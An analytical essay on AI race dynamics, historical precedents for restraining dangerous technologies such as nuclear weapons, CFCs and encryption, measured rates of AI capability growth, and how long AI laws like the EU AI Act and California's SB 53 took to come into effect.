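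### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that firms calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually choose. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

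A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had chosen it in half the rounds. Losers faced no setback. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum risk as with 60%, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Their taste for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Their regressions suggest that people took fewer risks when the maximum was higher, although a caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

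The danger may have made so little difference partly because the rules of the game reward even a tiny lead generously. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and, even in the most dangerous group, runs only a 10% risk of a setback, which raises the expected payoff to about 99 units.

The researchers found other patterns when they explored the data afterwards. In a simple regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant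 when the researchers left out participants' first-round choices. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations may not be causal. They also simulated a population whose members tend to copy the strategies that earn most. At a 10% maximum risk, the most successful strategy was to always choose Unsafe. At 60% it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. Higher risk therefore favoured a cautious start, much as it favours pacing in the formal models.

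Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game in groups of two to five. They found no common strategy among the models and no consistent effect from adding players. Models with good recall of the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs, and rewording the game's description could change their choices. The results are little evidence of what people or companies would do.

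Even the human experiment differs greatly from decision-making at an AI company. The participants played briefly for small sums, could not talk to each other, and risked only their own winnings. AI companies can negotiate, and their decisions pass through boards, lawyers and safety teams. But a disaster caused by a company could also hurt people who never agreed to the risk, which gives the company less reason to be careful than the participants had. The experiment is some evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but it doesn't show how often companies would race.

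### Which game the companies are in

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. This is sensible, because changing the risk alone turns the worked game from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But the estimates of the people who run the companies matter most.

Some leaders of AI companies have hinted that they would rather pause together than race. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so". Amodei said he would also prefer a joint pause, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

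These answers fit both games. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, each firm prefers mutual pacing to mutual racing and would advocate it. The games differ in what a firm would do once it was sure its rivals had slowed down, and a public statement is poor evidence of what it would do then.

Better evidence would include:

- What a lead is worth. Sales records could show how many customers leave a company that falls a few months behind, and how many return when it catches up. If customers switch easily, the prize comes up again and again and no single race is decisive. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.
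- How risk depends on speed. Companies could give evaluators their own estimates of the danger at different rates of development, including what they expect if only one of them races. A single overall figure for the chance of doom doesn't settle which game they are in.
- How long progress stays hidden. Evaluators could record the time between a new capability's first appearance inside a company and the day its rivals learn of it.
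- How rivals respond when a company slows down voluntarily and they can confirm it. If they keep racing, that suggests a prisoner's dilemma, while an assurance game would lead at least some of them to slow down too.

Evidence of the last kind is the most direct, and Anthropic's delay of its next training run is a chance to collect some. But rivals that continue at full speed may do so because they doubt the delay will last, so the test is fair only if outsiders can confirm the delay.

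## What the history of restraint shows

Game theory can suggest when competitors would hold back, but finding out whether they have requires historical evidence. The most useful cases are those in which someone stood to gain a lot by going ahead.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has listed many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, often after others had declared them inevitable. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he mentions a nuclear weapon that Edward Teller conceived but nobody built, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

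Some items on the list had little to do with refusal. Investors ignored mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and electric cars lost American buyers partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. Maas rates his cases by how strong the restraint was and how relevant they are to AI, though he calls the ratings subjective. Six better-documented cases show more clearly who refused, how, for how long, and who went ahead anyway.

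### Nuclear weapons

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (quoted in RealClearWorld, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening*, 2021; date and setting from Gard, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). By 1970 there were six, counting Israel, which had built a bomb in secret. By 1975 there were at most seven, and today there are nine.

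Kennedy had recently read a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973, according to Carl Robichaud's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* in Asterisk. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually got it, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build a bomb, but most of them refrained.

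Yusuf (2016) reviewed decades of predictions and found that nuclear weapons consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected, partly because states had many incentives to abstain. Forecasters had assumed that any country able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the physical ability. Kennedy, however, qualified his forecast with the words "unless we are successful". He was warning of what would happen without a policy, and there are few nuclear states partly because governments acted on such warnings.

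Robichaud describes several ways governments changed the incentives to build nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, so those allies needed the bomb less. Exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on common restrictions, and inspectors checked declared facilities. States that cheated risked sanctions or even air strikes. Over time, most governments also came to believe that nuclear weapons had little value for them. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up that option in 1968, after its leaders decided that a small arsenal would be expensive, might draw the country into a war, and would split the governing party.

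Keeping nuclear knowledge secret has worked far less well than controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting dangerous AI research, because the act made some nuclear information secret by default. But the knowledge soon leaked. A 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later ran an illicit network that supplied nuclear technology to other states.

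Non-proliferation also did little to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union were aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other. This seriously limits the comparison with AI, because pacing is supposed to slow the leaders, and the nuclear precedent is mainly about stopping newcomers.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The United States had no strong incentive to keep them because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and because its officials worried that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and more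 than 180 have joined.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had no proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992.

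The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Even inspectors might have struggled, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their programme better. The United States had in fact stopped, but it had no way to prove this, so its restraint did nothing to reassure the Soviet Union.

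Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and biological defence programme. AI companies also cite trade secrets when they limit what evaluators can see.

### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans a few years later. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a nearly complete ban, which took effect in 1996 for industrial countries and in 2010 for developing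 ones. Every country has now joined the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries economic reasons to join. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside it, so a country that refused to join would lose customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund to convert their factories. Chemical companies had fought regulation for a decade, but DuPont, the largest producer, changed sides once it expected to sell the substitutes.

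The United States would have gained from the protocol even if it had cared only about its own citizens. The American government estimated benefits of about $3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, against costs of about $21 billion. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the largest producer did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Some people still cheated. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned type had been rising for several years. Air measurements, which can detect emissions even from hidden factories, traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

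### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would insert genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. Several signers were leaders in the field, so the request also covered their own research.

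As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the pause. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the risk. The more dangerous experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a couple of years later, when the feared harms had not appeared.

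The incentive was strong but mostly scientific, since almost no biotechnology industry existed. Genentech, the first major company in the field, started in 1976. A scientist who broke the rules risked losing grants and reputation, and nobody had to give up the research for good. Even so, in 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the institutes had not yet certified. The group destroyed the results and repeated the work.

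The full pause lasted only about seven months. It is good evidence that researchers can agree to wait while they work out precautions, at least if they control most of the relevant laboratories and don't yet work for rival companies, but it can't show that scientists would refuse a valuable technique for decades. The moratorium also had a clear way to end, and any effort to pace frontier AI development would need one too.

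### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child, including those that pass genes to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

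Berg was among the scientists who called for a worldwide moratorium on creating gene-edited children in March 2019. No treaty followed, but many countries already banned the practice, and China strengthened its criminal law. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly allowed it.

Chinese rules and a strong scientific taboo had failed to stop one ambitious person with modest resources, but they do seem to have stopped others from following him openly. But most parents had little incentive to edit embryos. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have a healthy child by screening embryos instead, and nobody knows how to edit an embryo reliably for complex traits such as intelligence. American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025. The taboo will face a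 harder test if the technique becomes safe and offers something that screening can't.

### Encryption

During the Cold War the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. This became a problem in the 1990s, when ordinary companies and customers needed encryption to do business on the internet. American companies could generally export only software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher found one by trial and error in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

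Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case. Supporters printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and people overseas scanned the pages into their computers. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them in 35 countries. The US government largely gave up its export controls on encryption in January 2000 and allowed companies to export strong encryption in retail products.

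The controls had effects, but not the ones officials wanted. For years, many foreign customers used versions of American browsers with weaker encryption. Some websites still accepted the old export-grade keys long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit this to read supposedly secure traffic.

American export controls on encryption software were hard to sustain because the product was a small file that anyone could copy, the mathematics was public, other countries had capable programmers, and customers badly wanted it. The controls also applied only at the American border. Published AI model weights can spread in the same way.

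### The cases side by side

| Case | Incentive to go ahead | Who refused, and how | How long it held | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very strong for threatened states, weaker for protected allies | Most states, through alliances, export controls, inspections and threats | Decades, for most states | Nine nuclear states, secret programmes, vast arsenals |
| Biological weapons | Weak for the United States, apparently strong for the Soviet Union | Most states, by a treaty without inspectors | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union never complied | A secret programme employing tens of thousands |
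| CFCs | Moderate, then falling as substitutes appeared | Every government, by a treaty with trade limits and payments | Since 1987, with stricter terms over time | Smuggling and some illegal production |
| Recombinant DNA | Strong for scientists, weak for industry | Scientists, then the agencies that funded them | About seven months, then rules | Little; one known breach of the later rules |
| Heritable genome editing | Weak for most parents, strong for a few scientists | Many governments, by law, with a scientific taboo | Mostly, since 2018 | Three children |
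| Encryption | Strong for companies and customers | The US government, by export licences | Eroded within a decade | Nearly everything |

Nuclear weapons are the only case in the table where many actors gave up something of great strategic value for decades. Even so, the countries with the strongest reasons to build the bomb often did. Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get it. Some actors go ahead if their incentives are strong enough, but governments can reduce the number who do by changing the incentives of the rest.

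### Whether the refusers gave anything up

The research group AI Impacts has tried to find cases of restraint in which the incentive was large. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but declined because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. This excludes cases where a company drops a product because it would lose money.

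AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, here meaning ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The potential value is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year or more by the middle of the century, and opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments.
- Nuclear power, which some countries have rejected or made too expensive, at a cost to each of $1 billion to $10 billion a year or more, and thousands of lives.
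- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that doing without them during the Covid pandemic cost trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives.

These sums are far larger than most companies' profits, but they mostly measure benefits to the public. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, the group's summary of its findings, names this uncertainty about who could capture the value as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so they are likely to face a stronger temptation.

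Nuclear power is the best of the three cases for comparing countries. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, while Italy closed all of its own after a referendum in 1987. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites an estimate that shutting half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from avoiding waste and accidents was about $0.2 billion a year. Since the plants already existed and were cheap to run, unprofitability can't explain the decision.

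The American case is harder to interpret. By one estimate, new American nuclear plants produce electricity for $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, compared with $44 to $73 for natural gas, so a company that declines to build one may be avoiding a loss. But regulation helped make the plants expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts supposes that under better rules nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. At that price, replacing coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would save the country $16 billion a year.

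So a technology can be unprofitable because people restrained it. A regulator doesn't have to forbid an AI training run if tests, audits and liability make it a bad investment. Restricting use also slowed the development of nuclear power, because builders who complete few plants learn little about how to make them cheaper. It's unclear whether restricting use would slow AI in the same way, since a company can improve its models with little outside use, particularly if it uses them for its own research.

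The people who restrained nuclear power and challenge trials often had incentives of their own. Regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but hardly anyone holds them responsible for the benefits they block. This bias toward refusal can help a strict regulator withstand enormous economic pressure, but it can also lead the regulator to refuse things it should allow. Amodei's proposed agency might develop the same bias.

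### What the record leaves out

Estimates of how often restraint works depend on which actors a researcher counts. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one, and ten that acquired deliverable weapons (South Africa later dismantled its own). The ten that acquired weapons are 59% of the countries that launched a programme, 32% of those that at least explored one, and about 5% of all countries. The 59% figure makes restraint look like the exception, but the 5% figure includes many countries, most of which never had the means or a reason to try. The 32% figure seems the fairest, since exploring a programme suggests some temptation, although governments sometimes explore an option without much wanting it.

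Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because its failures are more visible than its successes. Most people know about the hydrogen bomb, but few have heard of Project Westford, an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications. Later observers also tend to assume that a project a government abandoned would never have worked. Maas therefore thinks his own list of cases of restraint may be too short.

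The historical record can also make restraint look more successful than it was. An agreement that is violated in secret counts as a success until somebody discovers the violation. A list of successes drawn up in 1985 would probably have included the Biological Weapons Convention, although the secret Soviet biological weapons programme was then near its height. Researchers who look for examples of restraint are also likely to find them, and they may leave out comparable cases in which people tried to stop a technology and failed.

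One researcher studied protests against geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops, and guessed how much the protests had raised the chance of particular outcomes. The guesses were 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt to approvals of modified crops in the late 1990s, but only 5 to 15 for Kazakhstan's decision to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. The researcher spent just two to four hours on each case and warned that the findings were uncertain. Because every case was at least a partial success, the findings also can't show how often protest works. The cases are more useful as counterexamples to the idea that voters never matter. For example, crop companies had a profitable product and spent heavily on lobbying, but still lost most of the European market.

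### Choosing the right comparison

Suleyman's 24 examples are general-purpose technologies, such as printing and electricity. Nobody has permanently stopped any of them, though some rulers delayed them for a long time. Maas's examples include Japan's restrictions on firearms, which lasted for about 250 years under the Tokugawa shoguns. Most people who want to slow AI would welcome a much shorter delay. But Japan was largely isolated at the time, and the shoguns' rule collapsed soon after foreign warships arrived, as we would expect from Dafoe's argument about competition.

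Critics of Suleyman's choice would rather compare frontier AI with other dangerous and costly projects. Individual inventors could afford early work on electricity and the telephone, but frontier AI costs billions of dollars. A few large companies do most of the work, and governments see it as part of a strategic rivalry. People also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, as they do with nuclear weapons but rarely did with the telephone. If the forces behind a technology determine whether people can restrain it, these similarities matter more than AI's range of uses.

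AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology for three reasons. AI has far more uses. It has no scarce ingredient like plutonium, since smugglers have already got advanced chips into China and better methods reduce the need for them. And even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

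The first two points are good reasons to doubt that governments could keep AI from spreading. The third partly supports the case for pacing. If the value of AI rises gradually, a developer that delays its next model gives up only that model's improvement over its current one, whereas governments that renounced the bomb gave up all of its value. This argument fails if one company could use recursive self-improvement to get permanently ahead, a possibility that AI Frontiers acknowledges but considers unproven.

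Neither comparison fits AI as a whole, and each is useful for a different question. The history of general-purpose technologies is a good guide to whether people will keep using AI, and almost nobody expects them to stop. Nuclear programmes are more relevant to whether a few companies could delay training a much more powerful model, because both involve large, visible projects. Once a model's weights are public, the encryption case is probably the closest. The history of recombinant DNA shows that people can restrain part of a general-purpose technology, since scientists paused two kinds of experiment and biotechnology still became an enormous industry.

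Even the comparison with large projects may overstate the political chances of restraining AI. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* cites nuclear power as a precedent for stopping AI, but one reader points out in a reply that AI pays off much faster than nuclear power. A company can train and release a model within a year and may break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to support strict regulation.

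### What the successes had in common

No single condition appears in every success, but several recur, and frontier AI meets some of them:

- There was something scarce or visible to control, such as enriched uranium or a small number of chemical plants. Training a frontier model requires a huge number of advanced chips, so AI meets this condition for now. A finished model does not.
- A few actors could make the decision and influence the rest. The superpowers leaned on their allies, and the agencies that funded biology could withhold grants. A handful of companies and two countries dominate frontier AI, which is favourable, but no one has similar power over both countries.
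- The refusers kept most of what they wanted. They had an ally's protection, a substitute chemical, or permission to continue their research with weaker bacteria. Under a halt or pacing, people could go on using existing AI models. Nothing yet offers a company or a government the same strategic advantage as being first with a better one.
- Others could detect cheating. Scientists could measure CFCs in the air, while the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden for nearly two decades. AI companies can now make progress that outsiders don't see, though embedded evaluators might change that.
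- People agreed about the harm, often after a shocking event. Photographs of Hiroshima and the discovery of the ozone hole persuaded governments in a way that theory had not. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed many people in the industry, but it did little damage, and experts still disagree about the danger.
- Restraint began before too much money depended on the technology. Biologists paused before there was a biotechnology industry, and American officials tried to restrict encryption just as online commerce was taking off. AI is much closer to encryption here, as Anthropic's record stock offering suggests.

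CFCs are the main exception to the last point. The industry was large and well established, but a profitable substitute offset that obstacle. Maas mentions other features that have helped countries or companies give up a technology on their own, including a long and uncertain path to profit and control by a single institution. Frontier AI has neither, and each generation of models earns money that helps pay for the next.

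AI containment may also have to meet a higher standard of success. Having nine nuclear states instead of 20 is a great improvement, because the danger grows with the number of states that have the weapons. AI Impacts' summary points out that a single AI system might be enough to threaten the whole world. If so, a policy that worked as well as nuclear non-proliferation could still fail to prevent catastrophe.

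Robichaud finds some encouragement in the slow start of the nuclear rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak when governments agreed on it in 1968, and they tightened controls only after India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Governments could likewise begin with modest rules for AI and strengthen them after a warning. But they had decades to strengthen the nuclear rules, partly because the materials stayed hard to make.

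Governments may have less time to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how they could keep that option, proposes that they gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as factories produce them. People could still run today's models, which the paper does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If someone creates a model that is, governments would also have to monitor every cluster able to run it, including small ones, which would cost far more than never training the model.

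## How fast rules and capabilities move

We can estimate how much time governments have to write rules for AI by measuring how far models advance while a law goes from proposal to enforcement.

### What models can do

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, tracks progress with the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

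chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. These hours are the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

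METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days when measured from 2024 onwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later gave estimates of about four months. In a year, a horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

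The 2026 values are uncertain. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of METR's tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data. In May METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March had already cut recent values by up to 20%, though at the four-month doubling rate that equals less than six weeks of progress. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

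The research group Epoch AI has a second measure, the Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It accounts for their difficulty, so Epoch can still rank models that have mastered the easy tests. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose by about 16 points a year, so on this index the fast progress appears to have continued in 2026.

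### Whether AI has already sped up its own development

That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim in September that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, gave a less dramatic estimate of a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company's internal data for 11 weeks and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause,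 and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Read simply, that means Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI.

Epoch's steady trend and METR's doubling can both be right if much of the acceleration is in models the public hasn't seen. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

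This is decent evidence for Amodei's claim, at least about Anthropic, although METR's baseline ends in October 2025, so it can't confirm that the change came in the summer. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave very little weight to the most striking numbers, which came from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

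In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. The length of OpenAI's real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied, so the gap is widening. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not published anything as detailed.

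METR and Naam looked at different companies and different kinds of work. Which measure matters more depends on the danger. Hacking is a lot like a benchmark task, because breaking into a computer either works or it doesn't, so Naam's data are not very reassuring about it. Full recursive self-improvement would also require AI to do the messy parts of research, and his evidence is a good reason to expect slower progress there.

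If development really has doubled in speed, a law that takes two years now arrives as late as a four-year law used to.

### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The member states agreed on their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine those providers on 2 August 2026.

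Most of the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start that day too. EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amending law to 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

California needed two attempts to enact a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 the following January, Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and generally report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

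New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December, and it now takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026, according to Amodei, whose company supported all three laws.

The table converts the main intervals into doublings of METR's time horizon.

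| Law | From proposal to effect | Months | Doublings at seven months each | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 63 | 9 | 16 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 to December 2027 | 79 | 11 | 20 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 to January 2027 | 22 | 3 | 5.5 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | 1.7 | 3 |
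| EU postponement of high-risk duties | November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 | 1.2 | 2 |

Nine doublings multiply the horizon by 2⁹, or 512. At that rate, a model limited to one-minute tasks when the Commission proposed the Act would have a successor capable of eight-hour tasks by the time the Commission could impose fines. The figures in the last column are too high for the first two rows because progress was slower before 2024. Counting seven months per doubling up to the end of 2023 and four months per doubling since then gives about 12 doublings for the 63 months.

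### What the count hides

The 63-month figure overstates how slow the EU was on frontier AI, because the Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations. The period is 38 months if counted from the Parliament's position in June 2023, which is still five doublings at the older rate and about nine at the newer one.

Doublings of the time horizon are also a poor measure of whether a law is out of date. The time horizon measures success at tasks, mostly in software, and a 512-fold increase doesn't make a model 512 times as dangerous. An employer's duty to check a hiring tool for bias matters just as much whether the tool runs on a model from 2021 or 2026.

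Rules with fixed numerical thresholds become outdated. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold is 10²⁶, as is the one in a Utah bill and in the main bill in Congress. A fixed threshold can fail in two ways. As methods improve, dangerous models can fall below it. If methods cut the necessary compute by a factor of three each year (an illustrative figure), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Meanwhile, ordinary models come to exceed it. Very few models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on that figure in 2023, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Newsom raised the first problem when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, but he later signed a law with the same compute threshold.

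Legislators can plan for this. The EU Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law and designate a model below it if the model's capabilities warrant it. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

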